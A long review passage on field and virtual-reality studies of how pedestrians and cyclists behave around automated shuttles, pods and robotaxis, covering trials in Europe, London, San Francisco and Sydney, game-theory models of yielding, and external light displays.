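The shuttle followed a fixed path, so it stopped when someone stood in the way. A pedestrian who believed she had priority, or who expected the vehicle to go around her, had no reason to move. Unlike a human driver, the shuttle could not wave, edge forward or steer past her, so it waited until she gave way or the operator on board intervened.

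Merat and colleagues call these observations anecdotal and give no count. CityMobil2 also had cameras on its shuttles in Oristano, but the video study covers only La Rochelle and Trikala. Stand-offs therefore happened, but how often is unclear. They mainly cause delay, because a stationary shuttle is unlikely to hurt anyone. The greater danger is that people misjudge what a shuttle will do next.

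The service was slow. *Automated shuttle service acceptance and business case effects* (Alessandrini, 2020) reports that the shuttles averaged between 5.5 and 8 km/h, depending on how crowded the promenade was. At the lower speed, a passenger who rode the full 1.3 km would save only about two minutes compared with walking, and would lose them waiting for the shuttle.

Stand-offs were not the only thing that slowed the shuttle. Driverless Future's *EU wraps up first autonomous bus demonstration in Italy with mixed results* (2014) reports that the team had planned a top speed of 15 to 20 km/h but reduced it to 12 km/h because of the crowds and the sensors' limited range. Towards the end of the trial, the sensors began detecting obstacles that did not exist, and the shuttle stopped for each one.

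CityMobil2 used the same promenade to show how street furniture can limit a shuttle's speed. At one point, a bench 4.5 m away blocked the view of a laser scanner mounted 25 cm above the ground. If someone emerged from behind it, the shuttle had to stop before that person reached its path. The project's figures for this spot fit the formula

v = a(D/u − t)

where v is the highest safe speed, a the deceleration, D the distance the hidden person has to cover, u that person's speed, and t the delay before braking. With a deceleration of 3.5 m/s² and no delay, the shuttle could travel at 34 km/h if only pedestrians walking at 6 km/h might appear, but at just 8 km/h if cyclists might appear at 25 km/h.

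These speeds are too optimistic because they ignore the delay. With a delay of half a second, the safe speed falls to about 28 km/h for pedestrians and 2 km/h for cyclists. The 28 km/h figure is safe only if the pedestrian is at least 4.5 m from the shuttle's path, because someone closer would reach it sooner. CityMobil2 suggested a barrier that would slow cyclists to 10 km/h. With the same half-second delay, that would raise the shuttle's safe speed from 2 to about 14 km/h. Changing the street can therefore help more than improving the sensors, although it would slow cyclists down.

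### What later trials have confirmed and changed

If the shuttles averaged 10 km/h, the film from La Rochelle and Trikala covers only about 1 per cent of the project's driving. Most people were new to the vehicles, and 82 per cent of Merat and colleagues' respondents had encountered them no more than five times. All the respondents had chosen to ride in one, so they were probably more favourable than the average passer-by. As in Jacksonville, staff on board could step in. The vehicles are now more than a decade old, so a newer model might avoid some of their problems.

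The best check on pedestrian behaviour comes from Oslo. In *Interact or counteract?*, De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues (2022) filmed two shuttles between May and November 2019, using fixed cameras at five places along a 1.2 km route that included ordinary streets and a waterfront where the shuttles were limited to 7 km/h.

In the areas that resembled shared space, more than 90 per cent of pedestrians who met a shuttle face to face moved out of its way, as did 85 per cent of those it approached from behind. Most people in CityMobil2's survey believed they had priority in such places, but people evidently don't always insist on it. This suggests that lasting stand-offs are uncommon, although shuttles slowed or stopped in about 40 per cent of the face-to-face encounters because people were slow to move. De Ceunynck and colleagues thought that most of those who stayed put did not realise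 the shuttle could not steer around them.

Deliberate provocation was rare in Oslo too. The coders found 21 cases, among several thousand interactions, in which someone behaved aggressively or took advantage of the shuttle's caution. They also found very little change in how people interacted with the shuttles over the months, which is some evidence against the theory that pedestrians will learn to exploit cautious vehicles. But *"Game over" for autonomous shuttles in mixed traffic?* (Bjørnskau, Aasvik and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with people in the same project, and De Ceunynck and colleagues report that Oslo's cyclists admitted to becoming somewhat less considerate.

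The Oslo shuttles failed to give way to pedestrians at zebra crossings in 20 of 78 interactions at one site and 16 of 32 at another. Human drivers did no better at either site, but if shuttles break the rules as often as drivers do, there is little reason to consider them safer because they are automated. The shuttles also cut in front of cyclists in 23 of 61 cases when turning right.

A more recent trial suggests that manufacturers can fix this. For *Evaluating unsignalized crosswalk safety in the age of autonomous vehicles* (2025), Avignone, Bassani and colleagues filmed a zebra crossing near a hospital in an Italian city. The shuttle gave way in all 33 of its interactions with pedestrians, whereas human drivers failed to give way in 20 per cent of theirs. The shortest time to collision was 1.8 seconds for the shuttle and 0.3 seconds for the human drivers. Pedestrians also hesitated less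 in front of the shuttle, where 12 per cent stopped for more than a second, compared with 24 per cent in front of other vehicles.

The shuttle achieved this by driving very cautiously. On average, it reached the pedestrian's path 7.7 seconds after the pedestrian had left it, compared with 2 seconds for human drivers. The extra seconds matter little at a single crossing, but on a busy street they would add up and slow the service. The sample is small, comes from one crossing in daylight, and excludes days with passengers on board.

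Caution can create other dangers. *Video observation of encounters between the automated shuttles*, an earlier study of an Oslo junction by Pokorny and colleagues, found frequent hard stops, which could make passengers lose their balance or cause a rear-end collision. According to De Ceunynck and colleagues, none of the hard stops for cyclists there was needed to prevent a crash.

On streets with other traffic, a shuttle that stops for a pedestrian may also tempt the driver behind to overtake. A pedestrian who steps out because the shuttle has stopped may not see the overtaking car in time. The US Department of Transportation's *Configure Automated Shuttle Speed and Signaling Systems to Improve Shuttle interactions* (2025) describes a trial in Rochester, Minnesota, that examined this overtaking and looked for ways to reduce it when it was risky. A pedestrian zone removes this danger by keeping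 other motor vehicles out.

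## Driverless pods in London and Linköping: do people take more risks around vehicles that always stop?

The shuttle at the Italian hospital crossing gave way to everyone, and pedestrians hesitated less in front of it than in front of other vehicles. If people come to expect this of all driverless vehicles, they may stop waiting for them to pass before crossing. Millard-Ball (2018) made this argument in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what someone else does.

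### A game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A pedestrian and a vehicle heading for the same spot are in a milder version of this game. The table shows an invented example, with outcomes measured in seconds lost. Whoever gives way loses 10 seconds, and in a collision each side loses the equivalent of 10 million seconds, or about four months.

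| | Vehicle yields | Vehicle keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian 0, vehicle −10 | Both −10,000,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | Both −10 | Pedestrian −10, vehicle 0 |

If the vehicle is certain to yield, only the first column applies. The pedestrian loses 10 seconds by waiting and nothing by stepping out, so she steps out every time.

If there is some chance that the vehicle won't stop, she should step out only when

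p × C < w

where p is the probability that it fails to stop, C the cost of a collision to her, and w the cost of waiting. Here, p must be below one in a million. If one driver in 100,000 fails to stop, stepping out costs her 100 seconds on average, ten times as much as waiting. This fits the observation by Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, that pedestrians usually give way to cars even when they have priority, because a driver might be drunk or distracted.

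An attentive driver would also brake for someone already in the road. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models the encounter as a sequence in which the pedestrian moves first and the car then either brakes or doesn't. So the main deterrent to stepping out today is the chance that a driver isn't paying attention, which automation is supposed to remove.

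By the same reasoning, people should be even bolder around low-speed shuttles. If being hit by one were only as bad as losing 100,000 seconds, a little over a day, stepping out would be worthwhile even if one shuttle in 20,000 failed to stop. But Millard-Ball's argument applies only where the vehicle has enough room to stop.

People may not calculate like this. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* linked a walking simulator to a driving simulator and tested 32 pairs of people. Behaviour varied greatly between pairs and did not match the standard game-theory solution.

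### Slow vehicles and walkable streets

A vehicle that yields to everyone has to wait for a gap in the flow of people. If pedestrians cross its path at random, its average wait is

W = (e^(qg) − 1)/q − g

where q is the number of pedestrians per second and g the gap the vehicle needs, in seconds. With a gap of 5 seconds, the wait is 1.5 seconds if someone crosses every ten seconds on average, 17 seconds if someone crosses every two seconds, and well over two minutes if someone crosses every second. A vehicle could therefore do well on a quiet street and hardly move on a crowded one.

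In the UC Santa Cruz news release *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compares the passenger's experience to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

Millard-Ball saw this as an opportunity as well as a problem. If cars are slow in city centres, more people may walk or cycle, and planners could move drop-off points to the edge of shopping districts. Huseyin (2016) reports in *Self-driving cars will pave way for people-friendly streets, says study* that Millard-Ball recommended shared-space designs such as the Dutch *woonerf*, a residential street where pedestrians have priority over cars.

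Cities could also fence off pavements and fine people who cross where they shouldn't, which would keep traffic moving but restrict pedestrians. Travellers could instead reject slow driverless cars and keep driving themselves. Huseyin also reports that pedestrians must be able to recognise driverless vehicles, or few human drivers must remain. Otherwise someone may step out in front of a driver who won't stop.

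Local driving habits could also matter less. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* explains that people now judge the risk of crossing partly by whether drivers in their city usually yield. If every vehicle yielded, visitors could cross as confidently as residents.

### A vehicle that might not yield

Engineers could deliberately restore some of pedestrians' uncertainty about whether a vehicle will yield. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a controller that repeatedly chooses between full speed and half speed as a pedestrian approaches. The probability that the vehicle has slowed down rises as the two get closer but never reaches 100 per cent, so the pedestrian can't be sure it will yield.

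Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. For safety, it moved at only 0.2 m/s (0.7 km/h), and volunteers had to place one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of their normal speed. A person on board held down a switch and could stop the vehicle by letting go.

Hardly any volunteers yielded 4 m from the point of conflict, but nearly all had by the time they reached it. They went first in 57 per cent of the recorded conflicts. This percentage is a poor measure of how bold they were, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer whenever the pedestrian had gone first and further back whenever the vehicle had.

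The volunteers behaved as if a collision were only as bad as a 3-second delay. Soni and Fox suggest that they trusted the operator on board to stop the vehicle, and that they were partly avoiding the discomfort of getting close to it. The operator had to make three emergency stops. The volunteers involved all said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive with no operator on board. This gives some support to Millard-Ball, although three stops in 540 crossings is not many.

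A regulator is unlikely to approve a vehicle designed to occasionally not stop for people. Soni and Fox argue that a real threat of collision may be unnecessary, because coming uncomfortably close could be enough to make people yield. But this would still use fear to move people, and those who can't see the vehicle or step aside quickly would suffer most.

### London: 330 encounters with driverless pods

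In *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, Hulse (2022) tested Millard-Ball's prediction on a real service. In 2018, the GATEway project ran four pods along a 3.4 km route in Greenwich, London. Part of the route was a path previously used only by pedestrians and cyclists. Each pod travelled at about 15 km/h and carried up to three passengers and a steward who could take over. Reflective windows hid the occupants' faces from people outside.

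Before the trial, 267 people who lived or worked in the borough were surveyed about the risk of becoming a road casualty, which they rated from 1 to 7, first with ordinary vehicles and then with driverless ones. On average, they thought driverless vehicles would be more dangerous for passengers but about equally dangerous for pedestrians, so they did not start out believing that it was safe to step in front of one.

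Two researchers then watched the path over five weeks in winter, mostly at lunchtime, and noted people's behaviour on a checklist. They recorded 66 people crossing a pod's path near a T-junction and 264 pedestrians, joggers and cyclists passing a pod on a straight section. They had also observed 200 people on the straight section when no pods were running.

Hulse had no comparison group of people meeting human-driven vehicles in the same place. The right-hand column of the table comes from earlier studies in other places.

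| | London pods | Human-driven motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed without waiting for the vehicle to pass | 89% | 60–65% |
| Hesitated after stepping out | 15% | 41% |
| Were inattentive, for example looking at a phone | 17% | 42% |
| Gave way in a shared space | 95% head-on, 73% from behind | 35–52% |

The first two rows suggest that people were bolder around the pods. Of the 66 people who crossed, 32 went in front of the pod, 27 started to cross as it approached but walked round behind it, and only seven waited. Just over half of those who crossed in front did so with the pod 10 m away or less. Hulse classed such gaps as unsafe because an average adult takes 2.6 seconds to cross the pod's lane, and the pod would travel 10.8 m in that time.

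However, the pod could usually have stopped. Under the earlier stopping-distance assumptions, it needed about 5 m. The observers did not record how many people crossed with less room than that.

On the straight section, 95 per cent of people moved aside when a pod came towards them, and 73 per cent did when one approached from behind. People in groups were less likely to move than people on their own. About 30 per cent slowed down and hardly anyone sped up. In the earlier studies of shared spaces, pedestrians gave way to human drivers only about a third to half of the time, though those figures also include crossings.

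Only two people deliberately obstructed a pod. A young man noticed one behind him but stayed in front of it, forcing it to follow slowly, and eventually let it pass with an angry gesture. Another man pressed his face to a pod's window, which made it stop.

Hulse concluded that the results did not support Millard-Ball's prediction. This conclusion is convincing for the straight section but less so for the crossing, where most people didn't wait and few hesitated. An ordinary car moving at 15 km/h might have produced the same behaviour, since the earlier studies mostly involved faster traffic. To separate the effect of automation from that of low speed, researchers would need to drive an ordinary vehicle along the same path at the same speed.

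The pods were also new, and Hulse warned that people might grow bolder as they learned how the vehicles behaved. However, De Ceunynck and colleagues saw very little change over several months in Oslo.

The pods also took space from pedestrians. Without them, 54 per cent of people walked in the middle of the path or spread out across it. When a pod came, most moved towards the open riverside, away from the construction hoarding on the other side. Stepping aside once is a small inconvenience, but Hulse warned that people who have to do it repeatedly may avoid the area or ride instead of walking. A shift to riding would resemble the Vienna simulation, in which many SAV trips replaced walking.

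### Linköping: cyclists moved onto the pavement

In *Investigating the behaviors of cyclists and pedestrians under automated shuttle operation*, Flötteröd, Pereira and colleagues (2022) studied a university campus in Linköping, Sweden. Two shuttles with a top speed of 14 km/h ran along a corridor otherwise limited to walking and cycling. The shuttles shared a cycle path in the middle with cyclists, and pedestrians had space on both sides.

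Two 3D cameras recorded the position of everyone who passed. The researchers analysed three weekdays in September, from 8 am to 6 pm, and compared movements with and without a shuttle in view.

| | No shuttle | Shuttle present |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians' average speed, same direction as shuttle | 4.5 km/h | 5.1 km/h |
| Pedestrians' average speed, opposite direction | 4.4 km/h | 4.8 km/h |
| Cyclists' average speed, same direction as shuttle | 15.1 km/h | 12.4 km/h |
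| Cyclists' average speed, opposite direction | 13.7 km/h | 12.8 km/h |
| Cyclists using the cycle path | 68% | 47% |
| Pedestrians using the cycle path | 7% | 5% |

Pedestrians walked slightly faster when a shuttle was present, a statistically significant difference. They may have felt hurried, or their speed may have risen because fewer of them were crossing the corridor at those times, as people may walk faster when going straight ahead than when crossing. Cyclists rode more slowly when a shuttle was present, but that difference was not statistically significant.

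Pedestrians mostly stayed at least 3 m to the side of a shuttle's line of travel, and more than 4 m when it was within 10 m of them along the path. Part of this distance is due to the layout, since someone on the pavement is already at least 2 m from the middle of the cycle path. Cyclists came much closer, in one case within 0.4 m.

The larger effect on pedestrians may have been indirect, since many cyclists moved from the cycle path to the pavement when a shuttle was using the path. A planner who looked only at encounters between shuttles and pedestrians would miss this, even though a cyclist on the pavement may be travelling faster than the shuttle.

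The study found no sign that people were exploiting the shuttles, but it was a weak test. Pedestrians rarely needed to cross a shuttle's path, and a shuttle was present in only 2 per cent of the data. The cameras also missed about 30 per cent of shuttle passages, so some movements recorded as "no shuttle" probably happened next to one.

### Linz: warnings from a vehicle on a fixed track

Many shuttles follow a fixed path, like trams, and can't steer round people. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments*, Del Re, Certad and colleagues (2025) imitated such a vehicle with a small remotely controlled robot on a university campus in Linz, Austria, to find out whether warnings would make people safer.

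Ten participants walked back and forth across the robot's track while answering trivia questions on a phone. They did this once with headphones playing music and once without. When someone entered the zone in front of the robot, the robot sounded a signal, the phone displayed a warning, or both. Some encounters, chosen at random, had no warning. The researchers obtained 187 complete recordings.

People stopped for the robot in 3 per cent of encounters without a warning and 18 per cent of those with one, so they usually crossed in front of it even when warned. These figures leave out encounters in which people wore headphones and only the robot gave a warning, because participants said they couldn't hear it reliably. The increase is less certain than it looks, because each person received about eight of the warnings counted here, and two people who always stopped when warned could have produced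 all 15 stops that followed a warning.

For people who crossed in front, the researchers calculated the post-encroachment time, which is how long after someone leaves the track the vehicle would reach the same point:

PET = d/v

Here d is the robot's distance from that point when the person leaves the track, and v is its speed. The average was 3.0 seconds without a warning and 3.4 seconds with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people wearing headphones, the increase was statistically significant. Those without headphones could hear the robot's motor, so they may have learned little from a warning.

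This measure works only when the person goes first. For people who stopped, the researchers used time to collision, which was also used for the near misses in La Rochelle and Trikala. But there were too few stops to test it, and in three of them they could not calculate it because the person was never on course to hit the robot. A shuttle operator would therefore need both measures and a count of how often people stop.

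### Getting through a crowd

A vehicle that only waits for people to pass may not move for a long time. *TASC* (2026), a paper on service robots, explains that software which ignores people's tendency to make room will judge every path through a dense crowd unsafe, so the robot freezes. Although a stationary vehicle is in theory the safest kind, one that blocks a narrow street may force people and bicycles into a smaller space.

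Human drivers often edge forward, for example to interrupt a stream of people crossing a side road, as doctoral researcher Obi Thompson Sargoni describes in a TransportXtra opinion article. A shuttle doing this at 1 km/h could stop within about 15 cm, on the assumptions used earlier, but it could still run over a foot or push against someone who has nowhere to go. Moving in short bursts can also confuse people, which researchers call the "halting problem". *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes self-driving cars that seemed to be waiting for another car but set off just as it did, leaving both stuck.

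Signalling can alert people who haven't noticed the vehicle. *Towards a Smart Interaction Strategy in Driverless Minibuses for Optimizing Pedestrian Interaction* (Jan, 2024) describes how the Kaiserslautern bus does this. Its cameras locate a person's joints, and software uses them to recognise activities such as texting and to tell which way the person is facing. The system rates someone walking towards the bus without noticing it as a higher risk. The bus then compares several paths and decides whether to steer round the person, signal or stop. When it signals, it starts with an LED display, adds sound as the risk rises, and flashes its lights when the danger is greatest.

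In one campus test, a man on the phone was walking ahead of the bus on a narrow path. He couldn't see the bus's display behind him, but he turned and made room when the bus played a voice message. Two people deep in conversation also noticed only the voice, then stepped to opposite sides. A pedestrian who was texting stopped when the display signalled not to cross.

Signals did not always help. One person who had clearly seen the bus stood in front of it anyway, and it had to stop. Jan also found that people became unsure what to do when the bus slowed down and signalled at the same time. Some left the path, while others ignored the bus.

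Jan writes that the system greatly reduced unnecessary stops, but does not say how many stops there were with and without it. Jan considered it impractical to measure the time saved because the number of people on campus varied so much with lectures, lunch breaks and weather. The tests therefore show that signals can work, but not how much faster they make the service.

It may also be unfair for a bus to tell pedestrians not to cross, because people on foot have priority in German pedestrian zones. Jan recognised that pedestrians are less content when they feel forced to yield, and tried to balance this against passengers' wish to arrive quickly. A loud spoken warning that is useful once could also become a nuisance to people who live or work along the route.

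Steering round people means they don't have to move, but it needs free space. *EvoPlan* (2026) includes a simulation of a robot among up to 50 walkers in a factory. With one person per 120 m², the robot kept about 1 m away from everyone and hit nobody. Above about one person per 60 m², it passed much closer and collisions began. With 50 walkers, or one per 24 m², it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run. Many shopping streets are busier than that. A bus is also wider than a robot, and it can swerve suddenly towards someone else, or towards a pedestrian who has stepped aside in the same direction.

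If there is no room to overtake, the vehicle can follow the person in front, which is safer but limits it to walking pace. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) included following among the options it gave respondents.

The software can also keep the vehicle moving because it predicts that people will make room. One widely used method assumes that the vehicle and the pedestrian will each do half of what is needed to avoid a collision. *TASC* points out that real pedestrians don't reliably do their half, and that the method fails when they don't. In London, 27 per cent of people did not move aside for a pod approaching from behind. A vehicle can use such a prediction to choose its path, but it must still be able to stop if the prediction is wrong.

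### Robotaxis that wait less

Robotaxis have given pedestrians much more time to learn how driverless vehicles behave. A reporter for Tech Brew (2023) took five Waymo rides in San Francisco and saw pedestrians keep well away from the car, apparently unsure whether it would stop.

They had some reason to be unsure. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to yield at a marked crossing. According to a summary in Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?*, Waymo said its cars look for signs that a person intends to cross, including forward movement. This could reward the behaviour Millard-Ball predicted, because someone who steps out is more likely to get priority than someone who waits at the kerb.

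Waymo has since made its cars more assertive. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reports that they had begun to roll forward before a pedestrian had fully cleared a crossing, as many human drivers do. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo manager Chris Ludwick said that overly passive cars become disruptive, and that the company needed "confidently assertive" ones to expand in San Francisco. A pedestrian told the newspaper he was caught off guard when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had walked past its front.

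Millard-Ball's three futures omit the possibility that an operator programs its vehicles to give way less readily, instead of accepting slow cars or asking the city for fences. These vehicles may still stop whenever a collision is likely, but pedestrians can no longer count on them to wait.

Passengers also notice the drawbacks of caution. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), a study that included users in Wuhan, China, participants described the cars as overly cautious, easily cut off by other vehicles and poor at judging whether a pedestrian wanted to cross. Some people go well beyond stepping in front of the cars. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that vandals attacked a Waymo while its passenger was inside and unable to get away. Such attacks have more to do with hostility than with saving time at a crossing, but they are also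 easier when a car won't drive off.

None of these accounts compares how often people step out in front of robotaxis and in front of ordinary cars, so it is still unclear whether familiarity has made pedestrians bolder. Pedestrians' beliefs about a car also matter as much as its programming. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley Crosswalk*, describes a two-year-old who fell on a San Francisco crossing as a Waymo approached. The car stopped within 13 feet (4 m) of her. Waymo said it would not have hit her, but her father considered it a near miss.

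## A shared pod on a Sydney campus: can lights and displays replace a driver's signals?

A pedestrian who is unsure whether a car will stop can look at the driver. If the driver meets her eye or waves her across, she knows someone has seen her. A driverless vehicle cannot give her these signals, so many designers hope to replace them with external displays such as light bands, symbols or text.

### What people read from a vehicle

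Researchers distinguish explicit signals, such as a wave, from implicit ones that people infer from movement, such as a car slowing down. *One Solution Fits all?*, by Lau, Jipp and Oehl, summarises research suggesting that people crossing in front of faster traffic rely mainly on its movement. Eye contact and gestures matter more at low speed and close range, especially when two people have misunderstood each other. In one study they cite, 84 per cent of pedestrians looked for eye contact with drivers. Losing the driver may therefore matter most where shuttles run.

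Video from the University of Sydney suggests that pedestrians and drivers there also coordinate mainly through movement. Wang, Hespanhol and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space*, analysed 5.6 hours of video from a small electric vehicle that a person drove through two pedestrian areas and a car park at about 7.6 km/h. Of the 304 interactions they counted, pedestrians changed course in 108, moved out of the way in 40 and stopped to let the vehicle pass in 22. They smiled in 27, nodded in three and gestured for the vehicle to go first in only two.

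These counts may understate what a driver contributes, because the drivers in Sydney avoided signalling to pedestrians and so gave them little to respond to. People also gazed at the vehicle in 128 interactions. The researchers attributed this to curiosity, but some people may have been trying to make eye contact with the driver.

The vehicle's movement was not always enough to alert pedestrians. A wheelchair user and two helpers, unaware of the vehicle, blocked a narrow entrance for two and a half minutes until a passer-by told them it was waiting. A wave would not have helped, because they weren't looking.

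### A light band with two audiences

In *Designing Interactions With Shared AVs in Complex Urban Mobility Scenarios*, Hoggenmueller and colleagues designed a display for a two-seat driverless pod on the same campus. They fitted 145 LEDs in a U shape around the front window, behind a milky tube that made them look like one continuous bar.

A shared pod must show people nearby what it is about to do and, unlike a private car, must also be recognisable to the person who booked it. The designers used the light's colour to identify the pod and the light's motion to show what the pod would do next. The light was white except when the pod was collecting a rider, when it matched the colour in that rider's app.

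Seven pairs of experts had helped choose the patterns from 12 candidates. They advised against red and green. The designers had meant green to indicate low speed and red high speed, but some experts read the colours the other way round. The experts also wanted subtle patterns most of the time, because pedestrians have priority on the avenue, and strong signals only for risky or unexpected events.

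| Situation | Intended message | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Driving along the avenue | The pod is driving itself and is aware of its surroundings | The middle of the bottom bar fades in and out every 2.5 seconds |
| Pulling over for a rider | The pod is about to pull over and stop | Light sweeps from the middle of the bottom bar to halfway up the sides and back every 1.2 seconds |
| Rider boarding | It is safe to get in | The whole band fades in and out every 2 seconds |
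| Pedestrian crossing in front | The pod has detected someone, who can cross safely | Light spreads across the whole band and turns yellow within half a second, then fades back |

### What 14 waiting riders noticed

To avoid putting anyone at risk, Hoggenmueller and colleagues filmed the pod with a 360-degree camera and showed the film to 14 people in a virtual-reality headset. Each viewer played a rider waiting for a purple pod. In just over two minutes, one pod drove past, a blue one picked up somebody else, and a purple one stopped for a pedestrian before pulling over towards the viewer. The researchers had only one pod with lights, so they filmed it three times and joined the scenes. The steering wheel had been removed, and the safety operator on board posed as a passenger.

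In interviews afterwards, ten of the 14 participants recalled the yellow warning, and ten recalled looking for their own colour. Only one mentioned the white pulse of the pod that drove past, and that participant had ignored it because the pod was clearly someone else's. Several had looked only at the colour and hadn't expected the light to mean anything else. One asked how a rider was supposed to know it was safe to get in, although the boarding pattern was meant to show this.

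The researchers suggest that people pick out the messages that serve their own goal or concern safety. This is plausible, but the yellow warning was also the most conspicuous change in the film, which may be why people remembered it. All 14 viewers also played a waiting rider rather than a passer-by, so the study tested only one of the display's two audiences.

Colour worked poorly as an identifier. Thirteen viewers had trouble telling purple from blue, and eight pointed out that a busy place would run out of colours. If people can reliably tell only six colours apart, a seventh rider waiting outside a station would have to share a colour with someone else. Colour-blind riders could tell fewer apart.

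Hoggenmueller and colleagues recommend keeping a light that riders can spot from a distance and adding a more specific identifier for close range, such as a number plate, a detailed screen or a message on the rider's phone. Identifying the pod only by phone would free the light band for information that everyone needs, but riders would lose the early notice that many of them liked.

The way the pod moved also affected people's trust. In early tests, it drove straight at the waiting rider, which members of the project team found threatening. The engineers then recorded a human driver pulling over in an S-shaped curve and had the pod follow the same path. Five viewers were more positive about this approach, but two still found it frightening. One viewer wasn't sure the pod had come for him because it stopped several steps away.

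Nine viewers said they trusted the pod partly because of how it behaved towards other people. It had both slowed down and lit up yellow for the pedestrian in front, so the interviews can't show how much the light contributed to their trust. Showing a second group the same film with the lights off would have helped to separate the two effects.

One viewer kept waving at the pod and later said she wanted to know that she was influencing it. A light band can replace a driver's wave, but it does not show whether the vehicle has recognised a pedestrian's gesture.

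### Lights that suit the place

A flashing vehicle may also spoil a square where people come to sit and talk. In a later study on the Sydney campus, *From Passersby to Placemaking*, Wang, Tomitsch and colleagues (2026) tried to design displays to fit the character of such a place. They started with a cyan light band that pulses when the vehicle is going to stop, and added one of three effects inspired by nature.

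Twenty-five people stood in a virtual copy of a campus street while a pod approached at about 7 km/h and stopped 2 m away from them. Each person saw all three designs and the plain band, then ranked them.

| Display | Added to the light band | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Paving tiles light up as the pod rolls over them | 1.84 |
| Wave | A projection like glowing sea waves spreads over the ground | 2.32 |
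| Plain band | Nothing | 2.80 |
| Glow | The whole body of the pod pulses blue | 3.04 |

People preferred the tiles, but they did not feel significantly safer with any of the three designs than with the plain band, and they felt less safe with the glowing pod. Their preferences may also be weaker than the paper suggests. It reports a test statistic of 51 for the rankings, but the average ranks in the table imply about 13. A value of 13 is still enough to show that people had preferences, but not that they clearly preferred the tiles to the waves.

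The researchers told every participant three times, starting three days before the session, that the pulsing light band meant the pod would stop and give way. Eight people still thought it meant they should get out of the pod's way, and some compared the pod to an emergency vehicle. Visitors seeing the signal for the first time, without that preparation, are likely to misread it more often.

Some people thought the tiles showed the pod's planned route, but each tile lit up only when the pod reached it. Someone who therefore assumed the unlit paving ahead of the pod was safe would be standing in its path.

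People who found a display attractive also tended to feel safe. Wang and colleagues argue from this that attractive displays could make people feel safer, but feeling safe may instead have made people more inclined to like the display.

### A display that made almost no difference

The Delft virtual-reality experiment by Li and colleagues, discussed in the first section, also tested a display. In about half the trials, the shuttle's front window showed a pedestrian symbol, green if the shuttle was going to stop and red if it wasn't. The 51 volunteers had learned beforehand what the colours meant.

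Pedestrians waited an average of 5.5 seconds before crossing, whether or not the shuttle had a display. The shuttle's behaviour mattered much more, as they waited 4.3 seconds when it yielded and 6.7 seconds when it kept going. The display had no visible effect on how long they watched the shuttle before crossing, and hardly any on how far they strayed from a straight path.

The likely reason is that people could see the shuttle slowing down. If a vehicle brakes evenly, the time it takes to stop is

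t = 2d/v

where d is the distance over which it brakes and v its initial speed. The yielding shuttles began to brake 12 m away at 15 km/h, so people had almost six seconds in which to notice. A display might help more with a vehicle that brakes late, but braking earlier would help too, and nobody would have to learn what it meant.

The experiment also examined signals from the pedestrian to the shuttle. As described in the first section, gaze and facts about the encounter together cut the model's prediction error by about 8 per cent. Separately, eye direction cut it by 4 per cent, head direction by 3 per cent and the facts about the encounter by 5.2 per cent.

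Eye direction helped most when the shuttle came from partly behind, where people had to turn to see it. Knowing only whether a person was looking at a shuttle did not improve the prediction. Head direction, which a shuttle on a real street would have to rely on, provided most of the benefit. Facts about the encounter helped only with predictions more than a second ahead, and made predictions half a second ahead slightly worse.

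### The case against displays

Most research on displays has dealt with crossings, usually with one person in front of one vehicle. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces* (2023), a review, also called for more work on cyclists. The two 2026 experiments took place away from crossings but still tested one person at a time.

In a crowd, someone may act on a message meant for another person. Suppose a pod stops for a woman on its left and shows a green symbol. A cyclist on its right can see the same symbol and may set off just as the pod starts moving again. The yellow warning in Sydney has the same weakness, because it can't show which of several people the pod has detected.

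One answer is to let the vehicle signal only facts about itself. *External communication of automated shuttles* (Mirnig, Gärtner and colleagues, 2022) describes displays that could show what the shuttle had detected, was doing or was about to do, but not tell anyone else how to act. The designers adopted this rule partly to avoid liability. It also makes signals safer in a crowd, where "you can cross" may be true for only one of the people who see it.

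The 2023 review reports an earlier review's warning that pedestrians could also over-rely on displays once they are used to them. If a fleet signalled a stop 1,000 times a day and was wrong once in 10,000 times, it would make a mistake every ten days on average. A regular pedestrian might never see one and might stop checking whether the vehicle is slowing down. Neither of the 2026 experiments could test for over-reliance, because the display always matched what the vehicle did.

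Engineers could prevent most false signals by switching the light on only after the brakes engage, instead of when the software plans a stop. But by then people can begin to see the vehicle slowing, so the light adds little. An earlier signal is more useful but also more likely to be wrong, since the software may cancel the stop.

Some people won't see a display. Everyone in the two 2026 experiments had normal or corrected eyesight, and Wang and colleagues left sounds for visually impaired people to future work. Sighted people can also miss lights, like the man on the phone in Kaiserslautern who had his back to the bus. In the 2024 video study, Wang and colleagues counted 29 interactions with people who were using phones and hadn't noticed the vehicle. Most of them changed course abruptly when they noticed it.

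A display doesn't have to reach everyone directly, though. In 25 of the interactions in that study, someone who had seen the vehicle warned a companion who hadn't. But someone walking alone and looking at a phone has to rely on a stranger, a sound or the vehicle's brakes.

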